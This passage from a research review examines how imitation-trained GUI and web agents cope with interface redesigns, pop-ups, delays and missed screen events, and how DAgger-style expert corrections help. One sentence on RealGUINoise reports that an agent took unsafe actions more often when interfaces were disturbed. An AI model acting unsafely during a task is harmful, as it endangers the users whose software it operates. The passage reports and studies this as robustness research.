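The pattern is less regular in the other two models. After training on version 1, Llama-3.1 8B scored 18.1% on that version, 17.8% on version 4 and 7.1% on version 5. When it trained on version 5, it did no better on that version than on the others. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a variant that reasons at length before it answers, trained on version 1 and scored about five points lower on version 5 than on version 1. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents fail more often the more the interface changes, but only the Qwen-3 4B results clearly support this.

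Some of the failure has nothing to do with redesign, because both agents learned little of use even for the design they trained on. Training on version 1 raised Qwen-3 4B's score on that version by only one point and halved the Thinking model's score, from 29.1% to 14.6%.

Plain behaviour cloning, which copies only the actions, gives the same impression. After plain cloning on version 6, Qwen-3 4B's score on that version fell from 23.0% to 18.1%. This drop could be chance, and the model scored 23.3% on version 6 in a separate experiment after learning actions alone, so it is safer to conclude that plain cloning didn't help than that it did harm. The Thinking model's score on version 6 fell from 29.5% to 11.0%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

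Plain cloning raised Qwen-3 4B's average success across all six versions from 25.3% to 38.9% on News. But it lowered the average from 20.3% to 11.5% on Wiki and from 18.6% to 11.1% on tasks that involve several sites.

### Training on several versions

The agent trained on versions 1 to 5 completed 29.7% of tasks on version 6, which was not in its training data. The agents trained only on version 1 or only on version 5 completed 12.9% and 17.8%, respectively. This is the strongest sign in the study that varied recordings prepare an agent for a new design.

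The agent trained on five versions had about five times as many recordings as the agent trained only on version 5, so much of its improvement may come from extra practice at the same kinds of task. It scored 10.9 points higher than the other agent on version 5 and 11.9 points higher on version 6, the new design. If it had mainly learned to cope with new designs, the gain on version 6 should have been much larger. A fairer test would train both agents on the same number of recordings, one using a single version and the other using five.

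Variety alone was not enough. The next table shows the three models' average percentage scores across all six versions after different kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
| Actions only, version 6 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Actions only, all versions | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Actions and reasoning, all versions | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
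| Actions, reasoning, memory and plans, all versions | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

Training on recordings of all six versions did not help Qwen-3 4B when it learned only the actions, even though the recordings covered every design in the test. It improved when it also learned the text that the expert had written before each action. The Thinking model's score stayed below its level before training, perhaps because the expert's style of reasoning didn't suit it.

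The added text included a note of what the agent had found so far and a plan for the remaining steps. These probably matter because the agent sees only the current page and its own earlier responses. For example, an agent comparing the death tolls in two news articles can no longer see the first article once it opens the second, so it has the first number only if it wrote it down. Training on recorded actions alone, however many, gives the agent no practice at writing such notes. On version 6, Qwen-3 4B scored 23.3% with actions only, 29.5% with plans added, and 38.5% with plans, memory and reasoning together.

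Learning this text is still imitation, and it still trains only on situations that the expert reached.

### Recording plans instead of clicks

A demonstration recorded on the old site is of limited use after a redesign, and having people repeat every task in every version is expensive. In TimeTraj, Ishmam and Marino's alternative, people provide a plan, which a redesign is less likely to invalidate. The instruction "Search for Biology and check whether the related pages include Biophysics" works as well in version 6 as in version 1, even though the clicks differ.

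The method has four steps:

1. Language models receive the goal and its correct answer, and draft a plan.
2. A person checks the plan in one version of the site and adds checkpoints, without mentioning anything specific to that version.
3. GPT-5 follows the plan in each of the six versions, while the system records its observations and complete responses.
4. An automatic judge discards the runs that end with a wrong answer.

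GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of the 768 training tasks. In small trials without human corrections to the plans, it succeeded in 60–70% of tasks. On a sample of 20 goals, correcting a plan took a person 27 seconds on average, while recording a demonstration the usual way took 1 minute 57 seconds per goal. When a site changes, developers can rerun the same plans to produce new recordings if they have a model that can follow them and the plans still make sense. A plan that ends with payment would need a correction if the shop now required identity checks.

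Training on new recordings can also weaken old skills. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B on version 6 and then on version 1, and the models' scores on version 6 dropped. They suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. Training first on recordings from another benchmark, WebArena-Lite, also lowered scores on TimeWarp. So how developers combine recordings seems to matter, as well as how many they have.

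### A theoretical case for more versions

Ishmam and Marino also give a mathematical argument for collecting more versions. Suppose that a site's possible designs follow some probability distribution, and that a developer draws k of them at random and collects M training examples from each. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on a new version ≤ training loss + B√(log(4|Θ|/δ)/(2kM)) + B√(log(4|Θ|/δ)/(2k))

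Here B is the largest possible loss on one example and |Θ| is the number of policies that training could produce. The term containing kM shrinks with every additional example. The last term contains k but not M, so recording more examples of the same design would not change it. It shrinks only when the developer adds versions, and going from one version to five would cut it by 55%.

The formula is useful for showing the direction of an effect, but not its size. Like Foster and colleagues' simple bound, it is far too loose for a real network. With 4 billion parameters and five versions, the last term is more than 60,000 times B. The formula also treats designs as independent draws, although a redesign usually starts from the previous design, and it applies to the imitation loss rather than the success rate.

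A second result covers one particular new version, u. If ℒᵥ(θ) is the expected loss of policy θ on version v, then

ℒᵤ(θ) ≤ min over training versions v of [ℒᵥ(θ) + disc(u, v)]

The discrepancy disc(u, v) is the largest difference in loss between versions u and v for any policy that training could produce. A policy's loss on a new design is at most its loss on a training version plus the discrepancy between the two. This bound fits the decline of the agent trained only on version 1, if later designs have a larger discrepancy from that version. But a developer can't calculate the discrepancy without examples from the new design, and so can't use the bound to predict how much a planned redesign will increase the loss.

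The discrepancy also depends on the form of observation. Two versions may have similar accessibility trees and look nothing alike on screen.

### Variation without training on one version

Without training on TimeWarp's websites, image-based agents had very different success rates across versions. Ishmam and Marino gave Qwen-3 VL 8B, which accepts images and text, screenshots with a numbered mark on each element. Its success rate ranged from 2.6% on version 1 to 21.4% on version 4. With accessibility trees, the same model scored between 19.4% and 27.5%. On the early Wiki, several image-based agents never found the search box at the bottom of the page and instead clicked on things that did nothing.

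This sensitivity may come from the model's earlier training, which probably included many more modern pages than pages from 2001. It can't come from recordings of a single TimeWarp version. Low ability alone doesn't explain it either, because another model, Gemma-3 12B, had nearly the same average with marked screenshots but ranged only from 7.4% to 14.8%.

Chance makes it harder to compare an agent's results across versions of an interface. Ishmam and Marino counted the goals that an agent completed in at least one version and failed in at least one other. These made up 75.3% of goals for the untrained Qwen-3 4B and 63.8% after the full training. They attribute these mixed results to the version, but an agent with a 20% chance of completing any goal would have mixed results on about 74% of goals after one attempt in each of six identical versions. Researchers also need repeated runs in the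 same version to separate the effect of design from luck.

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using six simple apps built for the study, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Seven agents were tested on 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. Each app came in eight variations: a default, three changes of appearance (a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read font), and four changes of content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial text).

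Researchers calculated the standard deviation of the reward for each task, both within one version of the interface and across all versions. If an agent always succeeds in the light theme and always fails in the dark one, the deviation is zero within each theme and 0.5 across an equal number of runs in both. A test in either theme alone would make the agent look perfectly consistent. In general, the agents' deviation was larger across versions than within one, and for Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS it was in many cases more than twice as large.

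Kimi-VL, a small open-weight model, varied the most. Its average success rate ranged from 4% to 63% across variations, excluding tasks it never completed in any of them. Over all 15 tasks, its success rate ranged from 2% with German or adversarial text to 29% in black and white. Changes in appearance alone produced a range of 12% to 29%, so much of its instability came from the text on the page. Stronger models were steadier on average. Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 69% and 82%, and GPT-4o between 78% and 84%. Both had the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot.

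UI-TARS, a specialised agent that works only from screenshots, completed 41% of tasks in the default design and 5% in the dark theme. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast may be responsible, but a separate test of screen resolution complicates that explanation. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, UI-TARS scored 69% in the default design and 6% in the dark theme, but at 1280 by 720 it scored 63% and 61%. The dark theme caused a serious problem only at certain screen settings, so a developer who tested one change at a time could easily miss the problem.

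The seven agents did not all learn from recordings alone, and OpenApps did not compare training methods. Its results show that agents can be sensitive to small design changes, but not that behaviour cloning causes this sensitivity. More recent models are sensitive too. In DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues found that changing only the visual theme moved Claude Opus 4.6's success rate up or down by 16 percentage points on average, although chance differences between runs contribute to that figure.

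Replacing an app is a larger change than redesigning it. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested agents on the same kinds of task as AndroidWorld, but in other apps with different layouts, labels and workflows. The average success rate of 11 agents fell from 38.7% to 27.3%. The agents that did best in the original apps tended to lose the most, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 29.0 points on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld. Part of a high AndroidWorld score may come from familiarity with its apps, but high scorers also have more points to lose, and some of the new apps may be harder to use. Results varied widely between apps, typically with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points, so the average loss is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do in any particular new app.

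## Pop-ups, delays and other events the recordings do not show

Live software can respond to the same click in different ways. When an agent presses "Search" on the kettle shop's site, it usually gets a page of results, but it may get an advertisement, a login request, a half-loaded page or a crash. The results may also appear in a new order because another kettle has gone on sale. All of this can happen even if the site's design hasn't changed since the recording.

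### One recorded outcome out of many

A recording shows only one of the next states that the transition T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) allows after each action. Suppose that 95% of clicks lead to the usual screen and the other 5% are split equally among five kinds of event, such as a login request. A ten-step purchase then has a 40% chance of including at least one unusual screen (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but 100 recordings of it would contain, on average, only one login request straight after "Search". The agent will therefore often meet unusual screens, with few examples of each in its training data. *Mind2Web* cleaned its recordings, which can make these events rarer still.

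Behaviour cloning also does little to train the policy to check whether its last action worked. In the recordings, a click on "Search" is followed by a page of results, which the expert then sorts by price. The rules "sort after searching" and "sort when the results are on the screen" therefore fit the recordings equally well. If a login request appears instead of the results, a policy that learned the first rule will still try to sort, and its click may land on the login window or on nothing.

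Chance also affects trial-and-error training, because a crash can follow a good action. DigiRL's training method is designed to allow for this.

### Interruptions in live Android apps

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, tested five agents on 152 tasks in eight Android apps, including the shop JD.com, the social network Weibo and the map service Amap. The agents attempted the tasks both with and without interruptions. Whereas Ullrich and colleagues set each app's appearance and text before a run began, these interruptions arrived in the middle of one. They fell into five classes, with shares that the researchers chose to resemble everyday use:

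- network problems, such as lost Wi-Fi (42.8%)
- system warnings about a low battery or overheating (28.3%)
- update prompts and feedback forms (10.5%)
- app crashes and freezes (9.2%)
- permission requests (9.2%)

Rules determine when an interruption appears. Before each of the agent's actions, the test system searches the list of elements on the screen for certain keywords. The rule for a map app, for example, lists "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". If at least three of these appear, the system opens a window requesting permission to use the phone's location.

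If the agent accepts, the phone switches to the settings page, where the agent has to turn on the location permission before returning to the map. If it refuses, the app closes because it needs the permission to work, and the agent has to open the app again. A recording from a phone that had already granted the permission would show neither the settings page nor the closed app.

The test system checks the screen after every action to see whether the agent has reached the task's goal. For example, a task to like a video succeeds when the button's property is "Liked". Detours and corrected mistakes don't count against the agent. Human reviewers checked the automatic results.

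Chen and colleagues also report a robust success rate:

robust success rate = tasks completed both with and without interruptions / tasks completed without interruptions

AgentCPM-GUI completed 91 tasks without interruptions and 36 of those with interruptions, so its robust success rate is 39.6%. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, gives the number of tasks each agent completed only with interruptions.

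| Agent | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions | Robust success rate | Tasks completed only with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% | 5 |

Interruptions lowered every agent's success rate, by 17.5 percentage points on average. AgentCPM-GUI's rate fell the most, by 33 points, which was more than half of its original rate.

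The robust success rate exaggerates how much interruptions harm inconsistent agents. With interruptions, GPT-4o failed 35 tasks that it had completed without them, but it also completed 22 that it had failed. A low-battery warning is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of those 22 gains are probably due to chance, and chance must also explain some of the 35 losses. The net loss of 13 tasks is small enough to be due to chance. UI-TARS has a much lower robust success rate than Gemini, yet the two agents' overall success fell by almost the same amount. A second run without interruptions would have shown how many tasks each agent loses by chance. Chance can't explain AgentCPM-GUI's result, since it lost 55 tasks and gained five.

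Agents had lower success rates when they couldn't dismiss an interruption. Many windows included a button for dismissing them, such as "Close" beside "Install Now", and agents usually clicked it. When Chen and colleagues removed that button, the agent had to go through the installation and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL's robust success rate was 41.3% in this case, compared with 96.2% when it had both buttons. For AgentCPM-GUI, the rates were 9.3% and 82.4%.

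An agent can also recover from an interruption and still fail. In one run, GPT-4o recognised that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the search term, although the box now held a suggestion from the app. The researchers think GPT-4o relied too heavily on its history, which still listed the term as entered. This is the same kind of mistake as sorting results that never appeared, but GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so imitation of app recordings need not be the cause.

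D-GARA compares finished agents rather than training methods. AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS were trained with reinforcement learning as well as recordings, so AgentCPM-GUI's steep decline can't be attributed to imitation alone.

More recent models are also vulnerable. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, on clean and disturbed versions of websites and phone apps. An agent passed a task if any of its three attempts succeeded. The disturbances reduced every agent's pass rate, by 13.8% to 78.6% of its clean score. Delays, incoming calls and other timing disturbances reduced pass rates by 35.3% on average, compared with 16.0% for changes in appearance. Unsafe behaviour also increased. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of clean runs but only 78.6% of disturbed ones.

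RealGUINoise doesn't compare training methods either, but it shows that a model's training is only part of the explanation. Two phone agents, AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E, both used GPT-5.5, and each passed 14 of 35 clean tasks. With disturbances, AppAgent passed three and Mobile-Agent-E passed nine. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few tasks, but the gap suggests that the software that controls what the model sees and how it acts also matters.

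### Why recorded interruptions understate the damage

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on recorded screens instead of live software. Its 5,318 tasks come from 392 websites and Windows programs, and 200 of them include an anomaly. The anomalies are failed clicks, login pages, captchas, advertisements, cookie notices, slow pages and lost connections. Agents can respond with two special actions, waiting and asking a person for help.

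Like other tests on recordings, GUI-Robust returns the agent to the expert's path after every step. In one task on the Chinese website 58.com, UI-TARS met an unexpected login page and chose to click "58.com". According to Yang and colleagues, that click would lead to an endless loop of redirections on the live site. The recorded test counts it as a single wrong action, so the score doesn't reflect the loop. Tests on recordings also can't respond to an agent's choice by sending it to a settings page or closing the app, as D-GARA does.

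GUI-Robust scores strictly, counting a task as complete only if every action and location matches the one recorded path. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of those with anomalies, while another specialised agent, CogAgent-9B, completed 14.4% and 2.1%. GPT-4o completed almost none of either kind, mainly because it couldn't locate elements on the screen. The two groups contain different tasks, so anomalies may not explain the whole gap. An agent that has never learned to ask a person for help will also fail any task that requires it. GUI-Robust tests existing models without training any, so it can't show whether static recordings caused these failures.

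### Events between two screenshots

An agent can see a pop-up that stays on the screen, but other events come and go between screenshots. According to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026), computer-use agents typically receive one screenshot every three to five seconds and no sound.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 desktop tasks that test what agents miss between screenshots. The four kinds of task involve sudden warnings or errors, information shown only briefly, lists that change order, and moments in a text or video that the agent must react to. In one example, a website displays "Cache Error" with an instruction to click "Refresh", but the message disappears before the next screenshot. The agent sees an ordinary login page and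 repeatedly clicks "Login".

The best existing agent in the test, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%. These agents also fail most of the ordinary desktop tasks in OSWorld, so the low scores don't measure the effect of the hidden events alone.

More training data can't remove the limit that missing observations place on an agent. Suppose the vanished message reads "Refresh" in half of all runs and "Use another account" in the other half, and everything else the agent sees is identical. The policy π(aₜ | ℓ, hₜ, oₜ) receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must assign the same probabilities to its actions. On its first try it can choose correctly at most half the time, however many recordings or live attempts it learned from. Training by interaction could still teach it to look for the message elsewhere, such as in a list of past notifications, if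 the program keeps one.

Showing an agent more of what happens on screen can help without retraining. Liu and colleagues recorded the screen continuously, selected the most relevant frames and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B. This raised its success rate from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of only three or four tasks. The complete system reached 22.1%, but it also used a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review progress and advise the agent. When Qwen3-VL-8B did the reviewing itself, the system reached only 11.3%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the stronger adviser.

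Li and Shi provide better evidence that observation matters. They gave nine unchanged models extra frames, transcripts of speech and a running text record of what had appeared on the screen, then tested them on 100 browser tasks with changing or spoken content. All nine improved, by 9 to 48 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 38% to 82%. About 19 points of its gain came from a better-organised prompt that included a list of page elements, and the other 25 from the added observation. The extra frames lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points, so more images were not always better. Neither study compares training methods. Their gains come from changing what the agent receives, and an agent that couldn't hear could not do the spoken tasks.

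Half-loaded pages cause problems both in what an agent observes and in how it is trained. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that waits a fixed time after each action before taking a screenshot. On 100 desktop tasks, the agent took a screenshot before the screen was ready in 9.6% of steps. In 17.4% of steps, the screen changed while the agent was choosing an action, and the action was no longer valid when the agent carried it out.

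Su and colleagues added a small model that monitors the screen, signals to the agent when a page has settled and cancels outdated actions. The two rates fell to 2.6% and 8.3%, with no change to the agent. Its success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs, so many of the timing errors were probably harmless on these slow-moving desktops. An agent also needs a way to respond when a page never finishes loading, which better timing doesn't provide. *WAREX* (2025) tests web agents with ten-second delays and server errors. The expected response is to refresh the page, as a person would, and agents could learn this through training.

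### Training with and without interruptions

Developers often present live interaction as the solution to brittleness. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, states that agents trained only on stored data are often brittle in unexpected situations, and gives this as a reason for online reinforcement learning. This assumes that the live software used in training produces such situations.

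Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tested this by training two existing phone agents, GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with and without anomalies. They used online reinforcement learning in an Android emulator. Each agent made eight attempts at a task, and training favoured the attempts that did better than average. One version of each agent trained in the ordinary emulator, and ten others each trained with one kind of anomaly added, such as pop-ups or a frozen screen. The anomalies left every task possible, and people did almost as well with them as without.

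The table gives success rates in per cent. For each anomaly, the "with anomaly" columns show the agent that trained on that same anomaly.

| Test | GUI-Owl before | GUI-Owl, ordinary training | GUI-Owl, with anomaly | UI-TARS before | UI-TARS, ordinary training | UI-TARS, with anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups, alerts and app jumps | 43.2 | 45.3 | 54.2 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| Part of the screen hidden | 57.6 | 58.9 | 66.5 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
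| Frozen screen | 42.4 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Repeated loop of screens | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 21.6 |

Ordinary training raised success by 6 to 7 points on tasks without anomalies, but by only 1 or 2 points on tasks with pop-ups. Training with pop-ups raised success on tasks with pop-ups by 8 to 11 points. So live practice in software where little goes wrong left much the same gap as clean recordings would, which suggests that the agents mainly lacked experience with such events.

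The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because Gan and colleagues did not also train an agent to imitate recordings of people handling the same anomalies. They said such recordings were costly and difficult to obtain. They also tested each agent on the same kind of anomaly it had trained on, so the gains may not carry over to events absent from training.

Even direct practice hardly helped the agents deal with frozen screens and loops. Gan and colleagues suggest that the agents pay too much attention to the current screen and too little to earlier steps. To notice a loop, an agent has to remember that it has already seen the screen and that its last response changed nothing.

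## Correcting the agent in situations it reaches itself

One remedy for compounding error is to let the agent make a mistake, ask an expert for the right action from there, and train on the answer. The agent still learns by imitation, but its own behaviour determines which situations the examples cover. Ross and colleagues introduced this idea in 2011 with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Researchers have since adapted it to agents that fix code and agents that operate a desktop.

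### How DAgger works

1. The expert performs the task several times, and behaviour cloning on these recordings produces a first policy.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the system stores every state it visits.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy.
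5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

Suppose the first policy opens the toaster advertisement. The expert labels that page with the correct action, clicking the back button, and the next policy trains on this example and the original recordings. If the new policy makes a different mistake, the expert labels the pages it leads to in the next round. The expert may take some of the actions in step 2, usually a smaller share each round, so that a weak early policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

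Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a simple model learned to steer from a human driver. More recordings of the driver did not reduce its falls off the track, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled images per round, the model stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do there, much like a desktop agent that keeps clicking a button that does nothing. DAgger added that situation to the training data, and the policy learned to get free.

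### Why the error grows linearly

The guarantee rests on two arguments, the first of which concerns the error rate on states the learner itself reaches. Each round trains on everything collected so far, so over many rounds the policies' average error rate approaches ε_N, the lowest average error rate any single policy could have achieved on all the collected states. At least one of the policies must do at least as well as this average.

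The other argument turns that error rate into a cost. Imagine a run in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over afterwards. A full run by the learner is T such changes away from a full run by the expert, so

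expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε_N + a constant

The required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. With ε_N = 0.02 and u = 2, the middle term is 0.4 for a ten-step task and 2 for a fifty-step task. For the same tasks, the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning is 2 and 50. The improvement depends on the expert being able to repair the agent's mistakes, because otherwise u can grow with T.

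The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss function, which large neural networks don't have, so it gives reason to expect improvement in today's agents but doesn't guarantee it. It also requires that some policy the model can represent does well on all the collected states, so it offers little for a model that can't read the screen properly.

### Live states and experts who take over

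In the kart game, a driver can label a stored image with the right steering angle at a glance. A screenshot of a half-finished purchase is harder to label because the expert has to work out what the agent has already done and cannot check whether the suggested click would have helped.

To check, the expert must take over in the running program and finish the task. The program must be in exactly the state the agent left it in, including open windows, changed settings and half-edited files. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* notes that such states are hard to revisit, reproduce or reset, because an agent can reach them only by carrying out the actions that lead to them.

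Having the expert take over and finish the task also lets developers discard every run that fails, provided an automatic test can judge the final result. As Lauffer and colleagues point out, the original DAgger asks the expert for only one action at a time, so it is unclear how a test of the finished task could assess that action.

### Switching to an expert partway through

Lauffer and colleagues call their version on-policy expert corrections, where "on-policy" refers to the part of each run that follows the student's own policy. The student model starts to fix a software bug. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the system rewrites the history into the expert's usual format and hands the run to the expert. The expert is not told that another model took the earlier turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested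 it.

The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed all the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns. They also removed runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Such runs sometimes passed the tests on easy bugs, but they taught the student to loop.

The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter student did on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

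| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 complete expert trajectories | 34.4% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete trajectories | 39.0% |
| 3,000 complete expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete trajectories | 40.0% |

Replacing some complete trajectories with corrections, while keeping the number of examples nearly the same, led to 23 more solved problems in the smaller comparison and 20 more in the larger one. Either difference alone could be partly luck, but a student model with 7 billion parameters also gained more from corrections than from complete trajectories. A mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

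Choosing which turns to train on mattered as much as the corrections. When training also covered the student's turns, the larger model's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which erased almost all of the gain. Without the repetition filter, the score was 36.4%. Training this student entirely on its own successful runs made it much worse, even though those runs had passed the same tests and filter.

Switching to the expert later seemed slightly better. With equal numbers of examples, the student scored 31.0% when corrections began at turns 0–6 and 32.6% when they began at turns 16–30. The difference is eight problems, too few to settle when the expert should step in. The corrections also did little to stop the student from getting stuck. Even after the best version of this training, loops accounted for 54% of the failures in which it submitted no fix, compared with 58% before.

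### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. At every turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher provides a label either way. The teacher takes every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. Each round covers 512 software tasks, and training uses every run that ends with a valid submission, whether or not the code passes the tests.

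In another version, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the task, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' design. The main difference is that the teacher also labels the student's turns. The table gives success rates on 466 SWE-bench Verified problems for students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
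| Imitation of complete teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its text | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat ordinary imitation by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one. Some of that gain may come from having more data, because ordinary imitation used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the mixed method used as many as 2,560 runs. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training samples, the mixed method solved 26 of 100 problems and ordinary imitation solved 19.

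In on-policy distillation, the method in the third row, the student takes every action and is trained to bring its word probabilities closer to the teacher's. It started slowly. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 13% of the 100 problems with distillation and 20% with mixing. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which a weak student's runs go wrong so early that the teacher's feedback is of little use. Distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models usually keep private. Reinforcement learning from test results alone barely helped either student, but it used a smaller set of 293 tasks, so the comparison isn't fair.

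In the best-performing version, the student takes only 40% of the turns even in the last rounds, so the chance that it acts five times in a row from any given point is about 1%. Its training therefore covers the immediate results of single mistakes, but almost never a long loop that the student caused itself. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share of turns to shrink towards zero, so it doesn't cover this schedule. Both students scored lower when they were allowed to stray further before the teacher finished the task, but only by about a dozen problems each.

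Both studies used code repositories, which suit the method unusually well because a system can restore the files to a fixed starting point, tests can judge the result, and the history is text that student and expert can both read. A virtual desktop can offer the same conditions if someone builds the starting files and the automatic checks. A live website usually can't be reset or checked automatically, and Li and colleagues list web navigation among the areas that still need testing. Training on the expert's actions while keeping the student's mistakes as context doesn't depend on resets, automatic checks or a text history, and it has also worked on screens.

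### Guided continuations on the desktop

*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* brings the idea to desktop programs without a stronger model to take over. The expert is a copy of the agent itself, with a page of notes about the task. The procedure has four stages:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times, and an automatic check sorts the attempts into successes and failures.
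2. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from Google, turns these attempts into notes with four parts: a plan, the important controls and files, known traps, and signs that the task is complete.
3. For each task that the agent failed but the guided copy can solve, the agent takes the first k steps without notes, and the guided copy then tries to finish. This repeats for every k from 1 to 20.
4. The agent trains on expert trajectories, its own successes and the successful continuations. It never sees the notes during this training.

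One set of notes is for the task of replacing every question mark in a document with an exclamation mark. It includes a warning not to tick "Regular expressions" in the search window, because a question mark has a special meaning in that mode. After training, the agent should leave the box unticked without the reminder.

A continuation enters the training data only if it passes the automatic check and an AI judge finds no accidental success, needless loop or unsafe action. As in Lauffer and colleagues' method, the agent sees its own first k steps as context but isn't trained to reproduce them. When the researchers trained on the whole run instead, the results were worse. The four stages then repeat with the improved agent, which fails in new ways and can solve some tasks it couldn't solve before.

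Qwen3-VL-8B's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 32.7% to 55.1%. The score of a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, rose from 31.9% to 58.4%, and STEP3-VL-10B's rose from 24.1% to 53.2%. The gains varied by task type. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75 office tasks, up from 39, and 32 tasks involving several programs, up from 14. In the "daily" category, which the training set represents with web browsing in Chrome, it solved 18, up from 15.

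These gains are measured against models that had no such training, so they include whatever the agents learned from the expert trajectories, which came from several more advanced models. The first round brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 45.7% with the notes and 39.9% without them, so the notes account for about six points. Adding the four parts of the notes one at a time raised the score by 0.5 to 2.5 points per part, steps too small to rank the parts.

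The range of takeover points also affected the score. The first-round score of 45.7% came from the full range of 1 to 20 steps, while four narrower ranges scored between 41.0% (for 10 to 15 steps) and 43.2% (for 5 to 10 steps). But the full range also produced more examples, so the test doesn't show whether variety or quantity raised the score. The scores for the narrower ranges differ by a handful of tasks.

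The researchers also tested the trained agent on finishing the same 142 tasks after a bad start. Averaged over all takeover points, it completed 39.2% of them without notes, compared with 18.9% for the untrained model. They take this as evidence that the agent learned to continue from off-trajectory states. But the gain was about 30 percentage points when the agent took over after one step, and only 11 after 20 steps. There is little to recover from after one step, so much of the gain probably reflects better knowledge of the programs, though recovery may explain part of the rest.

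This requires a lot of interaction because the system can't save a desktop partway through a run and has to start again for every value of k. For one task, the unguided agent takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 actions in each round, not counting the guided copy's actions. The researchers name this overhead as a limitation and suggest storing intermediate states. Training ran on 64 H100 processors, whereas Li and colleagues used four older A100s.

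People also had to prepare the starting files for 1,432 training tasks and complete every task by hand to confirm that the automatic check worked. The method saves people from demonstrating recoveries, but much of their effort goes instead into building environments where an agent can fail safely. It also produces few usable continuations for difficult tasks, because the agent can learn from the guided copy only when that copy succeeds.

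### Getting more from stored recordings

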